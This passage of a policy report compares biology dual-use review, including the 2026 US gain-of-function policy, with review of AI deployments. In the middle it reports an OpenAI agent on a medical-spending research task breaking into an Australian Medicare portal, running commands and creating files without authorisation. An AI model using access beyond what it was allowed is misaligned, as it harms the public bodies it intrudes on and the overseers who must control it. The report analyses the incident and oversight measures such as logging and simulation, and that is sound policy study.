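| Research covered | Work with engineered genetic material | Also natural human pathogens, toxins and prions; engineered plants no longer covered |
| Low-risk projects | No delegated review | One member or a small group may approve some kinds |
| Institution's commitment | Registers its IBC and updates NIH every year | Gives a written assurance, which NIH must approve and which lasts four years |
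| Incident reports | Available through freedom-of-information requests | Posted on the institution's website |

According to CITI Program, a compliance training provider, the draft would keep the rule that at least two IBC members must have no other tie to the institution. It would also require minutes and incident reports to stay online for at least five years. ABSA International warned in March that NIH's limits on perceived conflicts of interest and on how far away a community member may live already shrink the pool of people willing to serve.

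A draft template from NIH (2026) would require the minutes to record the risks the committee identified, the precautions it chose, its reasons, the vote and any member's conflict of interest. An institution could black out trade secrets, home addresses and details that would directly endanger security, but not the names of committee members or lead scientists. NIH took comments until October 19. Its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) gave fall 2026 as the target for a final version, which would take effect six months after publication.

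Public minutes would let researchers compare how dozens of real committees treat the same kind of experiment. Greene and colleagues could not do this because they studied experts working alone. But the publication rule covers meetings of institutional biosafety committees, and a university may review misuse in a separate institutional review entity. That university could publish its reasons for choosing the virologist's gloves and air filters without revealing whether anyone worried that her results might help someone start a pandemic.

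## Why did the United States replace its dual-use policy in 2026?

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace the merged DURC and P3CO policy, which was due to take effect the next day. Universities had already prepared for the merged policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Because the policy never operated, nobody knows whether it would have fixed the weaknesses that NSABB and GAO had found.

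In his order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight and of funding life-science research in China and other countries where the United States could not expect biosafety enforcement. He gave the White House science office 120 days, until September 2, 2025, to write a new policy. The office took until July 2026, and agencies had to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

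### The paused grants

The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, could have "significant societal consequences", and seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes. The outcomes closely resemble the seven effects in the 2014 DURC policy, such as making an agent resist treatment or infect new hosts. Such effects led to committee review under the 2014 policy but to suspension under the order.

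NIH stopped accepting applications for such work within two days. On June 18, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would suspend existing projects in the United States and end those run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight. It would not consider requests for exceptions. Scientists had until June 30 to search their own work for projects that NIH had missed.

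By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. Most of the 22 used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system.

NIAID staff had drawn up a list of projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged not dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. NIH said in a statement, reposted by OncoDaily as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment". Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, says Memoli's decision added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe. He also flagged 172 more awards for possible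 suspension.

The staff had done a quick form of case review. A pause without that review was faster and left less room for a lenient judgement, so it might be reasonable for a few weeks. But drug-resistant tuberculosis already exists in nature, and a long pause on studying it also does harm.

### A ban with a review beneath it

The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). It replaces the merged policy and the older DURC and P3CO rules.

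The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of the order's seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. One of the order's outcomes is making people more susceptible to an agent, and the policy extends it to animals and plants.

It also counts creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, as a way of making an agent more harmful. These microbes could in theory threaten all life on Earth, but scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

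A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could possibly lead to one of the seven outcomes. An agency may fund it only after a review by the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single board for the whole government.

Suppose the virologist wants to make avian influenza spread more easily between mammals so that she can identify the mutations responsible. Her project would very probably be banned because she seeks a listed outcome. The two influenza projects that the P3CO group cleared in 2018 would very probably be banned for the same reason. If she instead tests a new drug on the virus and resistant strains might emerge, her work could count as potential dangerous gain-of-function research and go to the board. A comparison of unaltered natural strains might need no federal review.

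The P3CO group asked whether an experiment's benefits justified its risks. The ITPRB mainly makes sure that projects stay outside the ban, if necessary by changing the experiments. The ban is not quite absolute, because a footnote directs reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. Agencies can request a faster review, within 30 days, in a health or farming emergency or for work critical to national security, but the ban still applies.

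US biology policy has therefore kept case review and put a ban above it. The change is weak evidence that case review had failed, since the government never tried the improved version and Trump's order was also about money going to China. Reviewers still have to judge whether a risk is "substantial", but the ban makes it much harder for scientists to win approval for the most dangerous experiments by promising benefits that may never arrive. That seems reasonable for a handful of experiments, but harmful if reviewers apply it to ordinary work on tuberculosis.

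### Too loose and too strict

The new policy covers any microorganism, infectious material or component of either that can harm a living thing, and some that only spoil food or equipment. It has no list of agents. It was also intended to settle the old argument about what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Research now has the "potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

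The policy does not define "substantial risk", although that phrase separates banned work from work that the board may approve. The law firm Butler Snow, in *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, calls the distinction critical and advises that institutions will need procedures they can defend. The policy also defines harm to society loosely. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and combined damage to activities such as farming, tourism, hunting and fishing.

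Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the merged policy an A minus in 2024 and found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, New York Times, 2024). He was less sure about its replacement, saying its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026).

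Both could happen at once, because the text supports either reading. A cautious university might treat every study of drug resistance as potentially dangerous, while another decides that the same studies could never do enough damage to count. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further than Lipsitch and said she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill" on infectious disease research. The text doesn't prove that intention, but the penalties could well have that effect. A scientist who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous gain-of-function research can lose funding, even if the mistake was honest.

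NIH director Jay Bhattacharya supports the policy. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes his argument in the Wall Street Journal that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and that scientists, institutions and funders should all be accountable. The American Society for Microbiology replied that the banned categories are so broad that stopping the work would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better facilities would help prevent accidents, but they can't stop someone from misusing published results.

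### Signatures, committees and a board

Before applying for federal money, the virologist must decide whether her project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and sign a statement giving her conclusion. A designated official at her university certifies the application. If she thinks the project may qualify, she and the university's institutional review entity (IRE) must first write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. They prepare a full assessment and a mitigation plan only if an agency is seriously considering the proposal, which avoids much of the wasted work that commenters feared in 2014.

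The ITPRB then aims to make its recommendation within 90 days. Its members are to come from fields such as microbiology, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement, and must have no conflicts of interest. The board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. If the project goes ahead, the IRE checks at least once a year that the virologist is following her plan. If the work ever looks as though it may fall under the ban, she must stop and report it within 24 hours.

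Most parts of the policy respond to a weakness in the earlier system.

| Part of the 2026 policy | Earlier weakness | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Definition by risk | Fixed lists left out coronaviruses | Key terms are vague |
| Ban on seven outcomes | Reviewers could clear very risky work because of uncertain benefits | Someone must decide what the ban covers |
| Signed attestations | Scientists working with unlisted agents often had nothing to declare | The scientist still makes the first judgement |
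| IRE analysis before an application | University review could come after the grant | No money for extra reviewers |
| One ITPRB | Only HHS had a P3CO group, and it kept its members' names secret | Funding agencies set up the board and make the final decision |
| Random audits | No independent body sampled unflagged proposals | Audits are optional |
| Loss of funding for up to five years | Scientists had less to lose by not reporting | Honest mistakes can count as violations |
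| Limits on research abroad | NIH could not properly supervise work in Wuhan | Agencies must judge other countries' oversight |

Attestations are still assurances from applicants who want funding. In 2016, NIH staff and a review committee decided that EcoHealth's coronavirus research did not fall under the funding pause. They relied largely on EcoHealth's own assurances and the Wuhan institute's reputation, according to emails described in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. Under the new policy, agencies must check the attestation for every proposal they are considering, and the board may check it again.

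### How much an audit deters

A negative attestation is a researcher's signed statement that a project does not fall under the policy. Each year the ITPRB may audit up to 25 percent of these, chosen at random. If it audited the full 25 percent and always detected false statements, it would have a 25 percent chance of catching any one false attestation. With five false attestations, it would have about a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of catching at least one.

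Those figures are the best case under the policy. The board could audit fewer statements, and auditors will miss some false ones, especially where experts disagree about what an experiment is likely to produce.

| Share audited | Chance an audit detects a falsehood | One false attestation caught | At least one of five caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 25% | 76% |
| 25% | 50% | 13% | 49% |
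| 5% | 100% | 5% | 23% |
| None | Not applicable | 0% | 0% |

A scientist caught lying can lose federal life-science money for up to five years. At the maximum audit rate of 25%, the expected loss is therefore at most 1.25 years of funding. That would deter most people who only want to avoid a few months of review, but it might not deter someone whose career depends on an experiment that the government will no longer fund.

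A university has more reason to worry, because the five false statements in the calculation need not come from the same person and an agency may treat a scientist's violation as the university's own. Funding agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which could expose a university to a lawsuit for making false claims. The university therefore has a strong interest in checking its scientists' attestations before the board does.

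Random audits would also let the board estimate how many projects escape review. The old system had no such estimate. If the board read 1,000 negative attestations and found ten that were wrong, about 1 percent of the rest would probably be wrong too. But the policy doesn't require the board to do any audits or to publish the results.

### Private money and computer models

The ban applies only to federal money. According to a footnote in the U.S. government's policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. In his order, Trump had asked for a strategy on privately funded work, and a draft law if necessary, by November 1, 2025. Almost nine months after that deadline, the government left the question to a working group in its policy. A pending Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would set up a security board by law, but that board too would review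 federal funding, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Universities that take federal life-science money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research in all their laboratories and report privately funded cases to their main funding agency once a year. Boston University would have had to report its chimera experiment if it met the definition, but the report might have come months after the experiment. The policy only encourages universities to stop such work when it is privately funded. For listed agents, this is arguably weaker than the 2014 rules, which required committee review regardless of who paid. A company with no federal money does not have to report anything, although failing to adopt similar oversight may count against it if it later applies for federal funding.

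The ban also excludes most purely computational research, even if scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents. The exception is work that involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The virology laboratory could therefore connect an AI model to its sequence-design software without going to the ITPRB. If it then applied for money to make a virus from one of the designs, the policy would apply to that proposal.

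One argument for waiting until that point is that a design can't infect anyone until somebody builds it. Separate rules on buying synthetic DNA also cover part of the process of turning a design into a virus. But people can copy a design and send it to others who don't need federal money to build it. The policy also counts the spread of dangerous information as a possible harm to society, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption. For now, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

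### Waiting for the board

The ITPRB was due by October 18, 2026, and the agencies' guidance by November 17. As of early December, neither appears to be public. In late November, Harvard Medical School still had the policy on the watchlist in *Immediate*, its running list of regulatory changes, and told institutions to keep checking for agency guidance. On November 13, NIH did publish guidance on the separate DNA rules.

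The delay matters most to the scientists whose work NIH stopped in 2025. In its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised to lift the suspension and begin processing potentially dangerous projects once both the guidance and the board exist. 虎嗅网 reported that 40 projects were still on hold in September, about half of them on tuberculosis.

Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up their review committees. One passage of the policy requires a committee only at institutions whose research has the potential for dangerous gain-of-function, while another requires one at any institution that receives federal life-science money. So a small college that only studies plant growth can't yet be sure whether it has to find five reviewers.

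## How does deploying an AI model differ from running a laboratory experiment?

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, propose extending the life-science category of dual-use research of concern (DURC) to powerful general-purpose language models. They start from the Fink committee's 2004 definition, which is not worded to apply only to biology. The definition covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security.

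Grinbaum and Adomaitis include only things with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, which rules out a kitchen knife even though a criminal might use one. They also consider the objection that pathogens exist in nature while people make AI systems. They answer that the altered bird flu viruses of 2011 didn't exist in nature before scientists made them.

They then rewrote the seven effects that bring a biology project before a committee.

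| Effect in the biology rules | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Helps people produce disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks |
| Defeats immunity or a vaccine | Outpaces countermeasures such as fact-checking and watermarks |
| Resists treatment or escapes detection | Behaves in ways that people can't predict, detect or reliably control |
| Makes an agent hardier or easier to spread | Disguises malicious code or text, and produces it faster than people can check it |
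| Changes which hosts an agent infects | Costs so little that many more people can misuse it |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes people dependent on AI and erodes trust in information |
| Creates a new agent or recreates a lost one | Produces new kinds of harm, or applies known kinds in new ways |

In biology, these effects single out a few projects, and a university committee often finds that none of the effects applies. The rewritten effects describe almost any capable language model, so the hospital, the virology laboratory and the anonymous subscriber would all get the same result. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on language models in general can count as DURC, though they add that this is no reason to prohibit it.

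The proposal's recommendations also concern the model more than its uses. They include standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent people who probe the model for unintended harm, and better training data. Developers should put hidden watermarks in a model's output so that software can tell it from human writing, but should not filter the output so heavily that the language becomes sterile. Developers, users and others should also settle who is responsible for what. None of this requires a committee to read a plan for a particular use, so although the proposal takes the name and the list from DURC, its recommendations are closer to model-level gating.

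The committee is harder to borrow than the list. It relies on several facts about laboratories, and many AI deployments are different.

### Tools that assume a known task

A virologist proposing an experiment can tell the committee what she will do to which virus and why. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that much existing AI regulation assumes a similarly specific purpose. Policymakers developed it for task-specific AI, such as a system that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. The developer trains the system on some past loans and tests its predictions on others whose outcomes are known. This test has an obvious target and covers the kind of case the system will meet in use, and others can repeat it and get the same result.

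Several regulatory tools depend on knowing what a system will be used for. An audit measures how well the system does its task, or whether it treats some groups worse than others. An impact assessment describes who might suffer if the system is used for that task. Testing before deployment is useful only if the tests resemble what happens afterwards.

A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between such scores and real work "often quite tenuous", partly because each customer changes how the model behaves by adding instructions or training it further. A high reasoning score is weak evidence of how well the hospital's version will write letters. Disclosure rules have a similar problem. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, calls for disclosure of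 the "factors in the data" used to produce an output. A bank could disclose those factors for a loan score, but the requirement makes little sense for a letter written by a model that has learned from billions of pieces of text.

Liability law also depends on knowing the task, because courts generally hold a company responsible only for harm it could have foreseen. A developer who builds a loan system with a bank knows what it is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model may never have heard of the hospital that uses it. Similarly, the law doesn't hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan by phone.

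It can also be hard to tell who is at fault for a mistake. The supplier of a component is normally liable only if the component is or becomes defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. This assumes that a court can still tell the component from the product. Suppose a software company retrains the model on medical records and the hospital then adds its own instructions. If a letter gives the wrong dose, nobody can cleanly separate the parts of the system to find which company caused the error. Wang and colleagues expect such cases to be long and expensive.

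They recommend that regulators mostly target uses and consequences, partly because rules about a technique can give people a reason to switch to another one. When European law put special rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky.

Use-specific review fits this recommendation well because it again gives the auditor a specific task to assess. Reviewers at the hospital could compare a few hundred of the model's letters with letters written by doctors, using the hospital's own instructions and data. The older tools still work for deployments with a narrow purpose, but they work badly for a chat app or a general assistant, whose purpose can change with every request.

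As an exception, Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on a model's technical properties if rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rules outweigh the drawbacks. They suggest help with biological weapons as a possible case. So even supporters of regulating uses may prefer a rule on the model for the danger that led governments to set up dual-use committees.

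### The agent in the Medicare portal

A clear and harmless purpose doesn't limit what an AI agent does. An agent is a model that can act by itself, for example by browsing websites and running code. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally was assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around four or five in the morning on June 19, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to the government agency Services Australia.

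In an email to the agency, OpenAI said the model had needed no account or password. The model had found that the server would run commands entered through the portal's public side. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. The Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, as far as the government knew at that stage, no personal information was involved (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

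No customer had deployed this agent, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), places the incident "during internal training and evaluation". The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would do the same. But OpenAI disclosed a breach at another Australian agency soon afterwards, according to ABC News's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026), so the incident was not isolated.

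A committee that reviewed the agent's task beforehand, using a form that asked only about purpose, would very probably have approved it, because research on medical spending sounds like work for a health economist. Biology committees can misjudge a purpose too. But while a virus may escape from a laboratory, it doesn't look for another route when its path is blocked, as an AI agent can.

A reviewer would have learned more by asking about the agent's access, such as which websites it could reach, whether it could send them anything except ordinary searches, and who would receive an alert if it tried. Biology committees already consider access when they name the high-containment rooms in which the virologist may handle her virus. An agent's closest equivalent to a room is its set of tools, accounts and network connections. This part of the committee's method carries over well to agents, and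 for them it is probably more important than the statement of purpose.

### Approval for something that changes

Biology projects change as well. The fictional Dr. Jameson in NIH's training exercise went back to his committee each time he changed a strain or thought of a new experiment. A similar duty could apply to AI, and the EU's AI Act already has something like it. Wang and colleagues note that under the Act, a company using an AI system can take on the provider's legal duties if it changes the system's purpose or substantially modifies it.

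A change of use is harder to notice with an AI model than in a laboratory. Dr. Jameson had to obtain a virulent strain, and the virologist would have to order materials and train her staff before starting something new. At the hospital, a nurse with access to the discharge-letter software could ask it about a dose straight away. Nobody would have to buy or install anything, and the nurse might not realise that this differed from the approved use.

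The model can also change while the purpose stays the same. If the developer replaces it with a newer version, the hospital's approval rests on tests of a model it no longer uses. A virologist's supplier cannot replace the strain already in the freezer. Even modest changes to a model can matter. Wang and colleagues report that adjustments after the main training can make the same model behave very differently on seemingly identical tasks. A committee could ask the hospital to stay on one version for as long as the developer offers it, and to repeat a fixed set of tests before moving to the next. But staying on an old version may also mean missing safety improvements.

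Giving a model new tools can matter more than updating it to a new version. If the virology laboratory connected its paper-reading model to a liquid-handling robot, the model itself would not change, but it could now do part of the experiment.

A committee could handle much of the change in a deployed AI system by listing in advance the changes that end an approval, such as a new tool, a new source of data or a new group of users. Everything else could wait for a yearly review, as in the DURC system. The list would need to be short enough that people aren't sent back to the committee every few weeks, but long enough that approvals still match the systems in use. Laboratories face the same trade-off, but their work changes less often.

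### Who is asking

A virologist can't easily pretend to be somebody else, because she has a job, colleagues, publications and a laboratory that an inspector can visit. An anonymous subscriber to an AI model has given only an email address, and could return under another name if a committee turned them down. They could also describe a harmless project and then use the model for something else. Identity checks make this harder, but they don't establish what people intend.

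DURC committees assume that the applicant is an honest scientist and that the danger comes from somebody else, who may read her results years later. They can rely on her to describe the work because she wants to do it properly and has a career to lose. With an AI deployment, the applicant may also be the attacker. A committee that depends on applicants' descriptions would be useful for reviewing careless hospitals and over-ambitious laboratories, but it would do little to stop somebody who lies on the form and even less to stop somebody who never fills it in.

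An attacker can also avoid having a project that anyone could review. A dangerous experiment requires a virus, equipment and trained people in the same building. When an attacker uses AI, each question might be one that a biology student would ask, and the attacker can spread the questions over time, across several accounts and several companies' models, then combine the answers alone.

A committee never sees the questions people ask a deployed model, because nobody submits a plan before asking them. Even a developer that examines whole accounts can't see what the same person typed into a competitor's product. Biology has a milder form of this problem, since a reader can combine two harmless papers into something dangerous. But the papers are public, so other scientists may notice the combination too.

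### Copies and physical obstacles

When a committee stops a biology project, somebody can lock the room and destroy the virus. Refusing an AI deployment may achieve much less, because a virology laboratory could switch to an open-weight model. Its university could discipline the staff for switching, but only if it found out.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis noted this difficulty in 2023 and, like Narayanan and Kapoor, contrasted AI with nuclear technology, which depends on scarce materials. Their examples of cheap models included Stanford's Alpaca, which its makers described as "surprisingly small and easy/cheap to reproduce".

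In biology, physical obstacles partly make up for this. Wang and colleagues describe a "risk chain" that runs from a person's intention to an idea, then to genetic data, a live organism, testing, and finally release. They ask regulators to identify the obstacles that existing rules depend on at each stage, and to work out whether AI weakens them. AI could shorten the early stages, suggest easily available materials in place of controlled ones, or speed up the work. Even so, they think the physical obstacles probably remain where AI only makes knowledge easier to get. The existing committee could therefore still review the virologist's lab work, whatever model helped her plan it.

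Cyberattacks and fraud have no comparable physical stage. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal didn't need a laboratory, a delivery of materials or a trained assistant. If a reviewer of such a deployment misses the danger, there may be nobody later in the process to catch it.

### Grants and experts

Universities obey the DURC rules largely because they could lose federal money. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that the main developers of language models lack this incentive because they mostly rely on private funding. They also point out that developers and users can work in other countries or in secret, and they worry that any system of governance will lack "teeth". They still value the DURC label as a political signal that language models affect the whole of society. That signal would help get a law passed, but it would not make a company submit its plans.

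A legislature could enforce rules with fines or bans instead of grant conditions, as the American state laws on frontier models do for some duties. Grants still give funders leverage over many of the organisations that use AI. A virology laboratory needs federal money even if OpenAI doesn't, so a funding agency could make review of risky AI use a condition of the grant. The same method could reach public hospitals, government departments and universities, but not individual subscribers to an AI service.

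Wang and colleagues note that a few large companies supply most of the models other businesses build on, and keep control of the systems they release. A law could forbid these companies to provide certain functions to a customer without approval. No company has similar control in virology, where thousands of laboratories can grow their own organisms.

AI deployments are also difficult to review because they have no shared science. Members of a dual-use committee may disagree about risk, as the study of iGEM projects found, but most have studied the same science and know what a change in transmissibility means. For AI, the hospital's plan needs doctors, a loan system needs people who know discrimination law, and an agent with internet access needs security specialists. Wang and colleagues add that each of these groups has its own priorities, vocabulary and tolerance for risk. Copyright lawyers,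 for instance, have court tests that separate lawful from unlawful copying, while specialists in biological and nuclear weapons tend to act before they have proof of danger.

A single national board for AI would need all of these people, or would spend much of its time looking for the right ones. Local committees would be easier to staff. A hospital already employs doctors, lawyers and computer security staff, and could form a committee from five of them, much as a university does for biology. The members would know little about how the model works, so they would need the developer's test results.

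The benefits of a particular deployment are easier to judge than those of a whole technology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite a catalogue of 21 kinds of harm from language models but find the benefits hard to quantify, because nobody designed the models for a specific purpose. The hospital can at least count the hours its doctors save on letters. It still can't avoid the vague wording that has troubled biologists. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention American guidance that scientists should consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", and a committee for AI would soon need similar phrases.

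### Logs and off switches

In some ways, AI is much easier to oversee than a laboratory. When a model runs on the developer's machines, software can record every request, answer and action. Someone reviewing a hospital's deployment could then read a random sample of a whole year's work, whereas a biosafety officer sees what a virologist does only on the day of the inspection. The developer can also withdraw access within moments, without having to account for every vial in a freezer.

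Reviewers could also test an agent before approving it by running it hundreds of times in a simulated environment with fake websites and fake patient files. Nobody can run hundreds of trials with a pandemic virus to see how often it escapes. Simulated runs might have revealed that an agent given a question about medical spending sometimes breaks into portals, but only if the simulation included a portal it could break into.

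But records help only if somebody reads them. By August 12, almost eight weeks after the Medicare breach, OpenAI's security team had documented it internally after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, using an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, three months after the breach happened.

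The records were valuable because they let OpenAI reconstruct what its agent had done, which Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed. But the delay would be hard to defend in biology. Under the July 2026 policy, a scientist has 24 hours to report work that looks as though it may fall under the ban. On September 16 OpenAI published six reports from the previous six months and a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how it will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour.

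Logging has other limits. The hospital's logs would contain patient records, so privacy law would restrict who could read them. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines decides for itself whether to keep logs.

### A million deployments

AI deployments are far more numerous than the biology projects that dual-use committees review, and they start much faster. A programmer can connect a model to a new product in an afternoon, while a DURC project can wait months for an approved plan.

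To illustrate the effect on workload, suppose that organisations start a million deployments in a year and that ten of them are dangerous. An automatic screen checks each deployment's description and passes suspicious ones to a human reviewer. It catches 90 percent of the dangerous deployments and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. A review takes 20 hours, and a full-time reviewer works 1,800 hours a year. All these figures are assumptions.

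- Dangerous deployments flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Harmless deployments flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- Reviewers needed: 10,009 × 20 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 110

Having people review all million deployments would take about 11,000 full-time staff. If an inexpensive screen can do most of the sorting, a modest-sized office could handle the work, so the number of deployments doesn't rule out use-specific review.

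The results depend heavily on how good the screen is and how often deployments go through it.

| Change to the assumptions | Dangerous deployments flagged | False alarms | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10,000 | 110 |
| Screen wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Screen wrongly flags 5% | 9 | 50,000 | 560 |
| Applicants hide their purpose, so the screen catches only half | 5 | 10,000 | 110 |
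| Updates send every deployment through the screen four times a year | At least 9 | 40,000 | 440 |

Dishonest applicants do the most damage in this table because they reduce what the office finds without reducing its work. The table also leaves out subscribers. If each customer of a popular chat app counted as a deployment, there might be 100 million deployments. The same screen would then raise a million false alarms, and the office would need 11,000 people after all.

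Only about one flagged deployment in 1,100 would be dangerous, so a reviewer handling 90 cases a year would see a dangerous one about once every 12 years. Reviewers would find it very hard to stay alert and would be tempted to approve everything. A reviewer who approved everything would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time but would stop no dangerous deployments. Managers could add invented dangerous cases to check that reviewers still notice them.

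A regulator could also reduce the workload by screening only deployments with particular tools, such as sequence-design software. If 50,000 deployments qualified and all ten dangerous ones were among them, the same screen would raise about 500 false alarms, enough work for six people. But the screen would have covered the agent that broke into the Medicare portal only if the regulator counted internet access as a risky tool, and many ordinary agents need internet access.

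## What happened where AI uses were reviewed one by one?

For 2025, US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI and marked 445 as "high-impact", a label that calls for extra precautions. Microsoft reviews sensitive uses inside the company, New York City requires audits of hiring software, and Anthropic has tried to hold the US military to limits written into a contract. All four efforts address uses of AI rather than models, and in each, someone who wants the use to go ahead has a large say in whether anyone else examines it.

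### Federal agencies and their lists

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to AI that could have significant effects. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "the principal basis" for an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). For each such use, an agency must report on testing before deployment, likely effects, later monitoring, and how people can appeal.

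Many of the listed uses are routine office tasks, but others affect people directly. The Department of Justice reported 170 uses that support law enforcement, and the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 166 in health and medical services. The basic counts also differ between sources. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56 agencies and a 105 percent rise in a year, while Brookings gives 41 agencies and a 69 percent rise, because the two start from different totals for 2024.

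Each agency decides which of its own uses are high-impact. The Biden administration had used a wider test, which also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that had carried the older warning label, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and one of the downgraded systems helps FBI field offices sort incoming threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

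An agency can say that about almost any system whose output a person reads before acting. A hospital could say it about discharge letters that a doctor signs. The signature is a sensible precaution, but under this test it might also exempt the letters from review.

The rules presume that some kinds of system are high-impact unless the agency finds otherwise. Agencies decided that 110 such systems were not high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), or about one for every four systems on the high-impact list. Some of those findings are probably right. But the news site FedScoop noted that agencies vary substantially in how many high-impact uses they disclose, which suggests that they interpret "high-impact" differently.

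Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the systems labeled high-impact and already in use lacked at least some of the required information about precautions. Where a field is empty, somebody may still have tested the system, but a citizen turned down for a benefit can't find that out from the list. Agencies may also waive individual practices, and no government-wide count of waivers appears to be public.

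The lists were also late. According to FedScoop, internal guidance from June 2025 gave agencies until November 4 to send their inventories to OMB and until December 2 to post them. The first deadline fell during a government shutdown, and both passed before the work was finished. The complete inventory was out by April 2026.

General-purpose models fit this system poorly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it impracticable to report every use of ordinary commercial software separately, so for common uses an agency only has to certify on a form that they exist. High-impact uses still need their own entry. But an employee might use the same chat assistant to edit a memo and to weigh a benefits claim, and the second use gets an entry only if somebody recognises it as a separate use. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from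 reporting.

Outside checks have so far focused on matters other than whether agencies carry out the minimum practices on their 445 high-impact uses. In an earlier audit of 23 civilian agencies, GAO told 15 to complete or correct their inventories. In March 2026 it recommended that OMB's guidance name the known privacy risks of AI, according to ExecutiveGov, and in April GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covered how agencies buy AI. Neither 2026 report settles whether agencies carry out the minimum practices.

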